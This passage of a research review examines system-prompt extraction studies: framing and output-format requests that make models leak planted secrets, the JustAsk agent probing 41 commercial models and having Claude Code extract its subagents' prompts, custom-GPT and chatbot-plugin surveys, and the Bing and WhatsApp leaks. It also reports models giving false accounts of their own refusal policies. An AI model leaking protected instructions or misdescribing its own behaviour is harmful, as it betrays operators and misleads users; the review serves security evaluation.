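The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of disclosure to the probability of non-disclosure. A ranking of framings would use the framing term. The framing × model term captures how much a framing's effect varies across models, and the wording term captures how much disclosure depends on the particular sentences the experimenters wrote.

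The wording of a framing can greatly change how often a model leaks a secret. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, planted a secret in AI agents that read web pages, and put instructions in the pages to leak it. They rewrote one framing in five ways and ran each version ten times on GPT-4o. The versions' success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and averaged 52%. An experiment that used only one version could have ranked the framing first or last.

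Their results also show why tests should be repeated. Two runs of 160 trials each, with identical settings, produced 51 and 64 leaks, or 32% and 40%. Which framings worked also depended on the model. One succeeded every time on GPT-4o and never on GPT-4o mini, while another never succeeded on GPT-4o but succeeded in 85% of trials on the smaller model.

If the effect varies this much between models, the number of models tested limits what an experiment can establish. *ASCII Attack* (2026), a jailbreak study with 43,113 responses from eleven models, compares requests framed as art criticism with matched controls and finds that the framing nearly tripled the odds of an unsafe answer. In an analysis of those eleven models alone, the standard error of the effect was 0.025 on the log-odds scale. It rose to 0.47 when the analysis treated the models as a sample from a wider population and allowed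 the effect to vary between models and topics. The 95% interval then ran from a 12% increase in the odds to almost a sevenfold increase. More conversations with the same eleven models would do little to narrow it.

A useful crossed experiment could take only 9,000 conversations, with six framings, five wordings of each, and ten attempts per wording on each of 30 models. That is a little over three times as many as Zoppi Serpa's team held in the late phase of their campaign, which produced one disclosure.

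### Requests for a particular output format

Some document tasks also change the form of the answer. If a patron asks for the library assistant's rules as a table and gets them, the assistant may have disclosed them because the request was framed as clerical work or because it asked for a table. An experiment has to vary the framing and the format separately to show which one mattered.

In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) asked seven models for their system instructions in 13 formats, changing only the format's name in the request. Some were structured formats that programmers use for settings and data, such as YAML, TOML and JSON, and others were ways of encoding or disguising text, such as Base64 and Morse code. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, and one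 each from Mistral, Microsoft and IBM, all well behind today's most capable models.

The team wrote 80 system instructions containing secrets such as access keys and internal policies. They kept 46 that the models protected under direct questioning, though the rates for the Mistral, Microsoft and IBM models are consistent with only 29 to 34 instructions being used. GPT-OSS-120B judged whether each reply leaked anything. It counted fragments, paraphrases and encoded text as leaks, a much broader standard than an exact match.

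| Requested format | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOML | 53% (IBM Granite 4.0) | 91% (GPT-4.1 mini) | 77% |
| YAML | 50% (IBM Granite 4.0) | 96% (GPT-4.1 mini) | 75% |
| List of files to ignore | 29% (IBM Granite 4.0) | 91% (GPT-4.1 mini) | 67% |
| JSON | 24% (GPT-4.1 mini) | 69% (Mistral Small) | 53% |
| Leetspeak (digits in place of letters) | 13% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 72% (Mistral Small) | 44% |
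| System log | 7% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 63% (Llama 3 8B) | 34% |
| Base64 | 4% (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 26% (IBM Granite 4.0) | 13% |
| Morse code | 0% (IBM Granite 4.0) | 20% (Microsoft Phi-3.5) | 11% |

Sahu and colleagues argue that the models leaked because they treated the requests as harmless formatting work. That doesn't fully explain why GPT-4.1 mini leaked in response to 96% of requests for YAML but only 24% of requests for JSON, since both are ordinary ways to write structured data and the rest of the request was identical. The team also noticed that adding one word to the name of one format consistently raised the leak rate.

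In the baseline, the team asked directly for the protected information, such as a key, but in the format requests they asked for the system instructions as a whole. A request for the whole instructions in ordinary prose would have separated the effect of the format from the effect of what was requested. The baseline leak rate was also zero by construction, because the team dropped any instruction that leaked the information under direct questioning.

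Low rates for Base64 and Morse code may partly reflect poor encoding. The team first checked that each model could produce the format, but a model that passed might still garble a longer text. It would then appear to have withheld its instructions when it had tried to reproduce them and failed.

In a second round, a reasoning model rewrote each system instruction as a set of explicit constraints, while the requests stayed the same. The leak rate for YAML fell from 61% to 4% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 63% in GPT-4.1 mini. In Llama 3, the rate for leetspeak rose from 61% to 65%. Since the wording of the instructions can affect leak rates, comparisons of framings also need to keep the wording of the secrecy rule constant.

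### Open requests with and without a secrecy order

*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* covers three types of request that ask openly for the system prompt instead of presenting the task as document work. One adds step-by-step instructions, another adds examples of good and bad answers, and the third places the request among harmless questions. The researchers tried all three on five models with three collections of system prompts.

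In the main condition, the system prompts contained no planted string and no instruction to keep the prompt secret. A reply counted as a success if its semantic similarity to the real prompt was at least 0.9. Success rates across the 45 combinations ranged from 29% to 99%. The table shows the rates for the collection with the longest prompts, before and after the team added a secrecy instruction.

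| Model | Step-by-step instructions | Examples | Among harmless questions | With a secrecy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 93.0% | 67.5% | 84.0% | 16.5% |
| Falcon 3 | 75.5% | 53.5% | 74.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.5% | 78.6% | 89.4% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4 | 45.5% | 60.0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 65.0% | 63.0% | 0% |

Nothing in these system prompts forbade disclosure, so the high rates in the first three columns may only mean that the models complied with a permitted request.

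The most effective request also depended on the model. Placing the request among harmless questions worked best on GPT-4 and worst on GPT-4.1. The team concludes that short prompts are easier to extract than long ones, but on GPT-4.1, step-by-step instructions extracted 80% of the long prompts and only 30% of the short ones, which came from another collection.

The secrecy instruction reduced the success rate to zero for GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 in all three collections, while Gemma 2 still disclosed 65% to 75% of its prompts. For each model and collection, the paper gives the same rate for all three request types, so these figures cannot show whether one type works better than another against a secrecy instruction.

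Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both models had orders to protect the code, and both disclosed it when the agent asked for an English paraphrase. Together, the two studies suggest that a request framed as document work can get past a secrecy order that stops an open request. The comparison is loose, however, because the studies used different system prompts, secrecy orders and thresholds for success. One study counted a single copied code as a success, while the other required nearly the whole prompt.

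Neither study of output requests separates framing from format. Sahu and colleagues changed the format but kept the same framing throughout. In the study of open requests, every request was for the exact text, and none was presented as document work. A cleaner test would use four versions of a request. The library's patron would ask either openly for the rules or for a translation of them, and would ask for the answer either as prose or as a settings file. If asking for a translation raised disclosure equally in both formats, the framing would be responsible.

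### A code and a rule

The library patron wants to know the rule on fee waivers. Checking a model's output for an exact match to a planted code is an imperfect guide to whether the model would reveal that rule.

In the examples of audit framing that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues print, the models decline to share their instructions but quote the code in the refusal. GPT-5 nano wrote that it could not reveal the secret code and then gave it. The printed translations and paraphrases restate the whole order along with the code. All of these replies count equally as disclosures, but only the translations and paraphrases would have given the patron a full account of the rules.

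A model can also disclose its rules without disclosing the code. When a small Tencent model filled in the annotation form, its first answer listed the prohibitions in its system prompt but left the space for the code empty. Exact match would count a disclosure only in the next reply, when the model supplied the code. If the prohibitions had been about fee waivers, the patron would already have learned them from the first answer.

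A model can also give away information about a secret by refusing some requests and not others. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was one of the 50 models that never disclosed the code. But when the researchers asked it to repeat lists of short strings, it refused 8 times out of 20 if the list included a fragment of the code and never if it didn't.

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) documents a subtler leak. Models received a secret word and then wrote stories or jokes that did not contain it. For jokes several paragraphs long, guesses between two candidate words were correct 72% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 70% for a DeepSeek model, compared with 50% by chance. Short jokes did not reveal the secret. Checking for an exact match would have found no disclosure in either the long or the short jokes.

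How well a model protects a secret also depends on the kind of secret. *PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) tested conversations in which users mentioned a private detail early and asked for it later. Across three models, social security and payment card numbers appeared in 0 to 6% of replies, while email addresses and phone numbers appeared in 46 to 81%. These were the users' own details, so the rates do not apply to system prompts, but they show that a disclosure rate measured for one kind of secret can be badly wrong for another.

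A rule also differs from a planted code because the model has to use it. The library assistant could do its whole job without referring to a code, but applying the rule on waivers affects its answers. A patron who asks about waivers several times and is always sent to the staff will guess the rule even if the assistant never states it.

Experimenters could plant a rule instead of a code. Half of the system prompts might say that staff can waive fees up to £5, and the other half up to £15, with the same instruction to keep the rule secret. The experimenters would check which limit a reply conveyed, in any wording or language, and correct for lucky guesses as Zhang did with the paired fictional scenes.

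## Deployed products: systematic probing and reported leaks

Researchers who study a deployed product cannot plant a rule in its system prompt, and they usually have no copy of the prompt to check the product's answers against. Some therefore question many products in the same way and look for patterns in the answers. Individual users have also published leaks from single products, and in a few cases the owner has confirmed them.

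### Forty-one models questioned from outside

Zheng and colleagues built JustAsk, an AI agent that questions other models about their instructions and learns which approaches work on each. In January 2026 they used it on 41 commercial models available through OpenRouter, with up to 20 attempts per model. The newest of these models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2-Codex, are now several releases old.

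The team reports that 33 of the 41 models answered a single message that openly invited them to describe themselves and their guidelines, with no persona, credential or clerical pretext. The other eight answered only after the agent had worked up to the question over several messages. These numbers are approximate because the paper's lists conflict. The full results include OpenAI's o1 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro among the 33, but a shorter table lists both under techniques that take several messages.

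Resistance varied with how the developer had released the model. The agent needed an average of 4.8 turns for the 12 models with private weights, 2.4 for the 23 with open weights and 1.3 for six community adaptations of existing models. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to commercial investment in safety.

Only one of the 41 successes, with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, included verbatim text, and 28 yielded only a basic identity and generic guidelines, which a model with no system prompt could also have given. Developers who use a model through an API normally supply the system prompt, so these models had none to recover unless the provider had added text. Some providers evidently do, since Grok's answer closely matched a prompt that xAI had published. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles at the first attempt but denied having a document it could quote. That denial may have been accurate,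 but the team recorded a success after a longer conversation.

The result for GPT-5.2-Codex is also hard to interpret. The recovered text was a template that the conversation had presented as fictional. Zheng and colleagues believe it mirrors the structure of the real prompt but had no copy of the real prompt to compare it with.

This uncertainty affects the team's conclusions about the industry's rules. The team treated the 41 recoveries, plus five from the coding agent Claude Code, as 46 system prompts and counted the prohibitions in them. It found that 83% prohibited help with illegal activity, 46% with malware and 37% with fraud. Zheng and colleagues infer that many providers lack comprehensive safety policies. But if a text is only a model's description of itself, it may omit prohibitions that the model does have. The team accepts this for child sexual abuse material, noting that its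 20% figure is probably too low.

### What agreement between answers measures

Without the true prompts, Zheng and colleagues judged success by whether a model's answers agreed with one another. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers, A and B, is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, a and b:

similarity(A, B) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

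The consistency score is the average of two such similarities. One compares answers to the same technique used twice, and the other compares answers to different techniques:

consistency = (similarity within a technique + similarity across techniques) / 2

A model counted as extracted if it scored at least 0.7. The reasoning is that invented instructions, unlike real ones, would change from one attempt to the next.

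However, a stock answer would also stay the same across techniques. The paper illustrates the similarity score with two answers from an unnamed model. Both say that a certain company made the assistant, that it aims to be helpful and safe, and that it refuses illegal requests. Almost any commercial assistant could give such an answer with or without a system prompt, yet the two answers have a similarity of 0.891. Only seven of the 41 real models had a higher similarity across techniques.

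The success rate also depends heavily on the threshold:

- at 0.70, all 41 models count as extracted
- at 0.75, 90.2%
- at 0.80, 73.2%
- at 0.85, 46.3%

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the two stock answers would pass even at 0.85.

Averaging can also hide disagreement. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 had a similarity score of 0.931 when the agent repeated a technique but only 0.650 when the agent changed techniques. The average, 0.791, counted as a success. Five of the 41 models passed this way, with a similarity across techniques below 0.7. The lower score matters more for studying framing because it suggests that the model's account of itself changed with how the agent asked.

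StepFun's Step3 named three different developers depending on the agent's technique. It correctly named StepFun when the agent claimed authority, but named DeepSeek in response to three other techniques and OpenAI in response to role-play. Its consistency score was still 0.770, so it counted as extracted. Microsoft's Phi-4 said it was OpenAI's GPT when the agent claimed authority, but correctly identified itself under role-play, formatting and documentation framing. The agent made only a few attempts of each kind, so chance may explain some of these changes. Still, an audit could not have safely relied on either model's answer to a single framing.

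Zheng and colleagues defend the score with the 0.94 correlation between agreement and accuracy, which shows that higher scores went with closer matches in the tests with known prompts. It does not show that 0.7 separates a real recovery from a stock answer. It also cannot show how a model without a prompt would score, because every model in the tests had one.

Some of the known prompts were also easy to match by accident. To test protective instructions, the researchers built each model's prompt from the identity and guidelines it had given when questioned earlier. A model that ignored this prompt and described itself as usual would therefore have produced something similar to it.

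Two comparisons with outside records provide better evidence that the method can recover real prompts. The prompt the agent recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published, and it included specific product information and the tags that marked off the policy section. For one component of Claude Code, the recovered text had a similarity of 0.94 to text others had obtained by decompiling the software.

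A third argument is weaker. Zheng and colleagues report that 91% of the recovered texts contain an explicit order of priority, as real system prompts do, but their full results mark such an order in only 12 of the 41 models.

Many of the 41 models have open weights, so as a control, researchers could run them with an empty system prompt and ask the same questions. If they scored around 0.8 without a prompt, a score of 0.8 from a commercial service would not be evidence of a recovery.

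### What framing adds to a plain request

To see which parts of JustAsk mattered, the team removed them one at a time in a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt. The simplest version just asked for the instructions. The second used only the request for introspection that had worked on most of the 41 models. The third chose at random from the full set of techniques, which included role-play, claims of authority, translation and reformatting. The fourth chose from the same set based on what had worked so far.

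The table gives the similarity between the true prompt and the best answer obtained within a given number of tries.

| Approach | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Introspection only | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.772 |
| Techniques chosen at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| Techniques chosen adaptively | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

The plain request did best with three tries, but adaptive framing was ahead by 0.088 with ten. Extra tries did not improve the plain request's results, presumably because the model gave much the same answer each time.

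Zheng and colleagues credit the improvement to adaptive selection. Variety seems to explain most of it, though, because random selection also reached 0.867 with ten tries, while adaptive selection needed five. The difference between the two methods at ten tries, 0.022, is too small to interpret without repeated runs, and the team reports none for this test.

Scoring only the best answer also favours approaches whose answers vary most. Ten different requests will produce some poor answers and some good ones, and the poor ones don't affect the score. The researchers could identify the best answer because they had the true prompt. A patron with ten different accounts of the library assistant's rules would not know which to believe, so the score of 0.889 overstates what framing would have given that patron.

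The plain request's score of 0.801 on Claude Sonnet 4 also compares well with other extraction methods. With three tries on that model, a catalogue of handwritten requests called Raccoon scored 0.757, a method that optimises its wording on a substitute model scored 0.722, and a model trained to infer prompts from outputs scored 0.673. Raccoon did much better than JustAsk on DeepSeek V3 (0.950 to 0.752) and Gemini Flash (0.941 to 0.812). On GPT-4o, the hardest of the four models in that comparison, JustAsk scored slightly higher than Raccoon (0.727 to 0.701).

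No framing was best everywhere. The adaptive version came to prefer documentation framing on Claude Sonnet 4 and a structured output format on GPT-4o.

The team also compared the full agent with an unguided one on six more models, running each version three times with five tries per run. The table gives the average similarity to the true prompt, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | Unguided agent | Full agent | Difference |
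|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.73 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.01 | +0.19 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.63 ± 0.05 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | +0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.60 ± 0.09 | 0.68 ± 0.09 | +0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.71 ± 0.09 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | +0.04 |
| Mistral Large | 0.55 ± 0.08 | 0.52 ± 0.08 | −0.03 |

The full agent did better on five of the six models, and its average advantage across all six was 0.07. For MiniMax, Kimi and Mistral, the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. Three runs are also too few to say much about any single model.

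This comparison measures the value of JustAsk's guidance, not of framing itself. The unguided agent lacked the list of techniques, but it was still a capable language model trying to obtain a prompt and could have thought of a pretext on its own. Only the test on Claude Sonnet 4 compares framed requests with a plain one, and in that test the framed requests did better only after several tries.

### Five production assistants

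Zheng and colleagues also tried JustAsk on five finished products: four command-line coding tools and Perplexity's search assistant, Sonar. Each had a real system prompt, which avoids the main weakness of the 41-model test. The table compares JustAsk, given 15 tries, with Raccoon's fixed catalogue.

| Assistant | JustAsk | Raccoon | Source of the true prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 0.872 | 0.919 | Public source code |
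| Perplexity Sonar | 0.680 | 0.450 | Not given |
| Codex CLI | 0.671 | 0.589 | Public source code |
| Copilot CLI | 0.669 | 0.455 | Not given |
| Cursor Agent CLI | 0.621 | 0.618 | Not given |

The results for Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are the most reliable, because anyone can read their prompts in the source code. The other three products are closed, and the paper does not explain how the team obtained the prompts it treats as true. If those prompts came from earlier extractions, the scores would measure agreement between two extractions.

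A similarity of 0.67 also doesn't make clear which rules an answer disclosed. The answer could have covered most of the prompt loosely, or covered one part closely and missed the rest. The test didn't include a plain request for comparison, so it doesn't show how much framing contributed on real products.

Claude Code, which provides a small comparison of that kind, consists of a main agent and several subagents that handle tasks such as exploring files and planning, each with its own system prompt. The main agent supplied its prompt when the researchers openly asked for it. They then had it ask the subagents for theirs. The subagents refused at first, but disclosed their prompts after the researchers told the main agent to use extraction techniques. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens.

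Here the same subagents refused a plain request and then answered a reframed one, which is better evidence that framing had an effect than a success alone would be. But this is one anecdote, and the subagents may have answered the second request by chance or because they had already been asked once. Zheng and colleagues also describe Claude Code as a system that did not explicitly enforce confidentiality, so the main agent probably broke no rule when it answered.

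### Surveys of custom chatbots

Large companies write the prompts for products like these, but many other chatbots come from individuals and small firms that configure somebody else's model. For example, anyone can publish a custom GPT in OpenAI's store, which is a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, files and connections to other services.

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested 14,904 custom GPTs in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. They drew a random 5% sample from a collection of 349,000 and dropped the GPTs that were no longer available. An automated tool then sent each remaining GPT the same preset requests, which covered seven kinds of attack.

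The paper's abstract reports system prompt leakage in 92.20% of the GPTs, while its introduction gives 92.90%. On either figure, more than 13,700 GPTs disclosed what looked like their instructions. Popular GPTs were not much safer from the attacks in general. When the team divided the GPTs into three bands by popularity, the most successful of the seven attacks worked on more than 98% of each band.

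Ogundoyin and colleagues counted a GPT as vulnerable if it replied with the kind of information requested. They did not require the reply to match the creator's instructions, so a convincing fabrication could count as a leak. They also did not require the creator to have asked for secrecy, so the 92% includes both GPTs that broke a confidentiality rule and GPTs that had no such rule.

The study found that 96.51% of the GPTs were vulnerable to role-play, meaning that they produced forbidden content when given a role. This figure, the study's highest, is a jailbreak rate and does not show that a role made the GPTs disclose their rules.

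*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) covers a different part of the store, the top-ranked GPTs in each category. It counted a success when a GPT output its instructions as asked, and it examined the consistency of those outputs separately. This separation is useful because a GPT that gives two different sets of instructions on two occasions counts as two successes, even though at least one of its answers must be wrong or incomplete.

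A library is more likely to add a chatbot to its own website than to publish a custom GPT. Many small organisations do this with a plugin, a ready-made component that connects the site to a commercial model. In *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), Kaya, Landerer and colleagues examined 17 such plugins and found traces of them on 10,417 websites in data from August 2024. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474. The researchers checked 200 of these sites at random and found a working chatbot on 125.

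The researchers looked for two weaknesses other than disclosure of rules. Eight plugins, used on about 8,000 of the sites, passed the conversation history from the visitor's browser to the model without checking whether it had been changed, so a visitor could add fake messages, including system messages. Fifteen plugins could collect text from the website for the chatbot to use, but did not separate the owner's text from material such as customer reviews, which might contain instructions from a stranger. About 13% of the online shops sampled had already exposed their chatbots to such material.

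The first weakness could give a claimed role the developer's authority. When a patron claims in a user message to be on the library's web team, a model trained on the instruction hierarchy can give the claim little weight. On a site with one of the eight plugins, the patron could make the same claim in what looked like a developer message, and the model would have no reason to rank it below the library's real instructions.

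Kaya and colleagues tested injected requests for tasks that the chatbot was not supposed to perform, such as writing code. These requests succeeded in 25 to 100% of cases when the plugin failed to keep the roles apart and in 0 to 25% when it kept them apart. The researchers did not measure how often a forged message led a chatbot to reveal its prompt in this comparison, so these rates cannot be used as estimates of leakage. The results do show that a model's resistance in a laboratory, where the experimenter delivers each message under its proper role, may not carry over to a website that uses the same model.

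### Bing Chat in 2023

Surveys cover many products but seldom have the true prompt for any of them. Owners have confirmed the text in some cases. The best known is Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology.

Microsoft introduced Bing Chat on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, obtained its initial prompt with a prompt injection that resembled documentation framing, treating the hidden text as part of a document. On 9 February another student, Marvin von Hagen, got the same list of rules by claiming the role of an OpenAI developer, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023).

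The prompt gave the assistant the codename Sydney and included an instruction not to reveal it. An extract that Willison (2023) posted the day after Liu's discovery also includes an instruction to decline any request for the assistant's rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Both students therefore obtained text that the developer had expressly tried to protect. It is unclear whether the developers of most of the custom GPTs had done the same.

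The two versions agreed on details that few models would independently invent, such as the codename Sydney and a rule against mentioning it. This was much stronger evidence than agreement on a general claim, such as trying to be helpful, which many models would make. But the second student could have seen the first one's results, and a search assistant might have found them online. On 14 February, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to The Verge that the prompt was genuine and called it part of an evolving list of controls.

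By Friday 10 February, Liu's original request had stopped working, but Liu then found another way to obtain the prompt. Ars Technica reported that Liu suspected only a small change to a content filter. A reported leak can quickly go out of date, and blocking one request does not necessarily protect the prompt.

The Bing Chat leaks do not show how well either framing worked in general. Nobody published how many users tried and failed to obtain the rules, or how many requests the two students tried before succeeding. A leak makes the news whether one attempt in ten succeeds or one in ten thousand, and a refusal hardly ever does. If Zoppi Serpa's team had published only the single disclosure from the late phase of their campaign, readers might have thought the model was easy to persuade.

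Successes go unreported too. A user who obtains the dull instructions of an unknown shop's chatbot has little reason to write about them, and a competitor who copies a valuable prompt has a reason to keep quiet. Published cases therefore over-represent famous products and surprising rules. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* mentions an earlier case, in which the blogger Shawn Wang used prompt injection to expose the prompts of Notion AI, a writing assistant. Such cases show that leaks are possible, but even a long list of them can't show how often attempts succeed or which framings work best.

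### WhatsApp's support bot in 2026

Rules can also become public without the model disclosing them. In *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, Saltman (2026) describes finding instructions for WhatsApp's support chatbot on 8 October 2026 in the code of the company's public help pages, where visitors could not see them on screen. Saltman then read all 545 pages that the help centre linked to and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them.

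Most of the blocks were harmless. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* that some pointed to other support channels and others explained that refunds for a paid version of WhatsApp went through the app store. Two were more controversial.

One instruction covered people who could not delete their accounts because they had lost their phone or number. The chatbot was to explain that WhatsApp would delete the account automatically, which could take 120 days of inactivity, or 365 in the United States. It was not to recommend contacting a data protection authority or any other regulator.

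When a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action, the chatbot was not to discuss WhatsApp's terms or its liability. It was also not to refer to privacy laws, even if the user brought them up. It could tell the user to consult a qualified legal professional. By contrast, WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe states that users can complain to a regulator and names the law that gives them this right.

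WhatsApp removed all 102 blocks between 15 and 18 October. It told WIRED the blocks were instructions for its support chatbot and had appeared on the pages because of a bug. A spokesperson said the company wanted the chatbot to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice.

The evidence does not depend on the word of Saltman, who had a commercial interest in the story as the founder of Redact, a company that sells tools for deleting social media content. The instructions appear in the Internet Archive's 9 October copy of the account deletion page but not in its 18 October copy. WIRED's journalists checked the archived code themselves, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), and WhatsApp acknowledged what the text was for.

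This makes the wording more certain than in almost any case of prompt extraction. No model had to repeat the rules, so none could have confabulated them, and no framing affected the text. Extraction might have missed the rules entirely. A user asking the chatbot about deleting an account would have had little reason to ask whether it was avoiding the subject of regulators. If the chatbot received these blocks only with the relevant help page, a request for its system prompt might not have revealed them either.

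The help pages contain the chatbot's instructions but no record of its conversations, so they cannot show how often it followed the rule about regulators or whether it would have admitted to having the rule if asked. To find out, someone would have had to question the chatbot while the instructions were still in force and compare its answers with the archived text.

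## Checks on whether the disclosed rules are true

A framing that makes a model write more about its rules may also make it invent more. Suppose the library patron asks the assistant to set out its policy on fee waivers in a table, with columns for who qualifies, the maximum amount and the exceptions. The system prompt has only one sentence on waivers, an instruction to leave them to the staff. A model that fills in every cell has to make up most of the table, and the result will look more official than a short, accurate answer. Diep's surgeon personas made up similar details when they described residencies that never took place. The patron needs evidence from outside the conversation to find out which cells are true.

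### Stated policies and observed behaviour

Mittal's audit looked for such evidence in the models' own behaviour. It covered OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind today's best models. For each category of harm, Mittal asked about the model's default response, its conditions for refusing, its conditions for complying and whether the wording of a request made a difference. The last question asked for a one-sentence summary of the policy. A judge model then sorted each set of answers into one of four types:

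- Absolute: the model states that it refuses every request in the category.
- Conditional: it refuses unless a stated condition holds, such as an educational purpose.
- Adaptive: both stated conditions and the framing of the request, for instance as fiction, change its response.
- Opaque: the answer is too vague or evasive to test.

In fresh conversations that did not mention the stated rules, Mittal collected 47,496 responses to test prompts. About 80% of them came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 harmful requests and 9,000 rewordings of those requests in forms such as slang, misspelt English and other languages. The consistency score for a category is the share of prompts on which the model did what its stated rule predicted:

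consistency = responses that match the prediction / responses that the rule makes a prediction about

For example, GPT-4.1 stated that it would refuse all requests involving threats and intimidation, so the rule predicted refusal on all 207 prompts in that category. The model refused 72 and complied with 135, which gives a category score of 72 / 207 = 0.348. A model's overall score is the average across categories.

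| Model | Categories with an absolute rule | Overall consistency | Refusals, original requests | Refusals, reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

The rewordings lower the scores a lot because they cut refusals by 19 to 52 percentage points and outnumber the originals twenty to one. A model that accurately described how it treats plain requests could still score badly. Some of the drop may also come from the scoring. An automated check counted a substantial reply as compliance if it contained none of 48 set phrases. Mittal's example phrases are in English, so the check may have missed refusals in other languages.

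The score also depends less on the stated rule than its name suggests. For SORRY-Bench requests, Mittal predicted refusal whether the rule was absolute, conditional or adaptive, reasoning that these requests include no legitimate purpose or framing. All 14,072 mismatches came from these requests, so the score mostly measures how often a model refuses them. None of the four rule types fits a model that accurately discloses that it usually helps.

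GPT-4.1's second place may partly reflect an easier test. Its 32 adaptive rules produced only about 113 mismatches, roughly the number expected from its average score on those rules (0.636) with ten original requests per category. The full set of rewordings would have produced more than 2,000. On absolute rules alone, GPT-4.1 scored 0.324, much closer to DeepSeek's 0.264 and Llama's 0.214.

Some individual cases are clearer than the averages. DeepSeek said it always refused requests for religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. The questions may have encouraged the false claim, because asking for a safety policy on a subject implies that the model has one. Mittal acknowledges that the format may push models towards absolute claims. This format is a kind of documentation framing, and here it seems to have led the model to invent rules as well as disclose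 them.

The score for o4-mini covers only the 32 categories in which it stated a testable policy. In the other 13 (29%), it would not or could not state one. Mittal treats this as an inability to articulate the policy, but the paper's example is a flat refusal to share it, and a model can refuse to share a policy it can describe. The judge was DeepSeek-V3.1, which Mittal calls external although it was one of the four audited models. When GPT-4o repeated the sorting, it agreed with DeepSeek on 87% of the rules, but it classified 13 of o4-mini's rules as opaque that DeepSeek had classified as absolute.

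The four models stated the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories (11%). Even where they agreed, their behaviour differed. All four claimed to refuse every request for advice on poisoning animals, but their consistency in that category ranged from 0.21 to 0.72.

### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

Newer models do not seem to predict their own behavior much better than older ones. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning. The newest included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers measured how often each model did certain things in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushed back, and asked the model to predict those rates.

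The researchers scored the predictions by correlation, where 0 means no relationship with the measured rates and 1 means a perfect one. They also asked each model the same questions about capable AI agents in general, and checked how well the other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behaviour.

| What the model saw | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
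|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself gave the worst predictions in both rows, though with the exact questions the gap between the first two columns was small enough to be chance. More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models answer from a general picture of AI assistants learned from text about them.

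The word "you" did have one consistent effect. When a high rate would be harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This fits Mittal's finding that models claim to refuse more often than they do. An auditor who wants a less flattering answer could ask how AI assistants usually behave, but the answer would not be specific to the product under audit.

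Training did not remove the problem. Four models trained on records of their own behaviour became better at some narrow predictions, but the training also changed their behaviour, so a model could end up accurately describing what it used to do rather than what it does now.

### Detailed accounts of a model's design

If models draw on a common picture of AI, they can agree about things that none of them knows. In *Another Blueprint in the Wall*, Khadangi (2026) held ten sessions with each of six models about its architecture, the arrangement of components through which it processes text. Companies usually keep the details secret. The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

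The role claim in this study described the audience. Khadangi first told the model that children were present and that one of them had asked the question. In later messages, Khadangi described the child as exceptionally good at mathematics and asked for more technical detail, then for a full diagram. The main question was what design the model would prefer to have, although Khadangi also asked about its present limitations.

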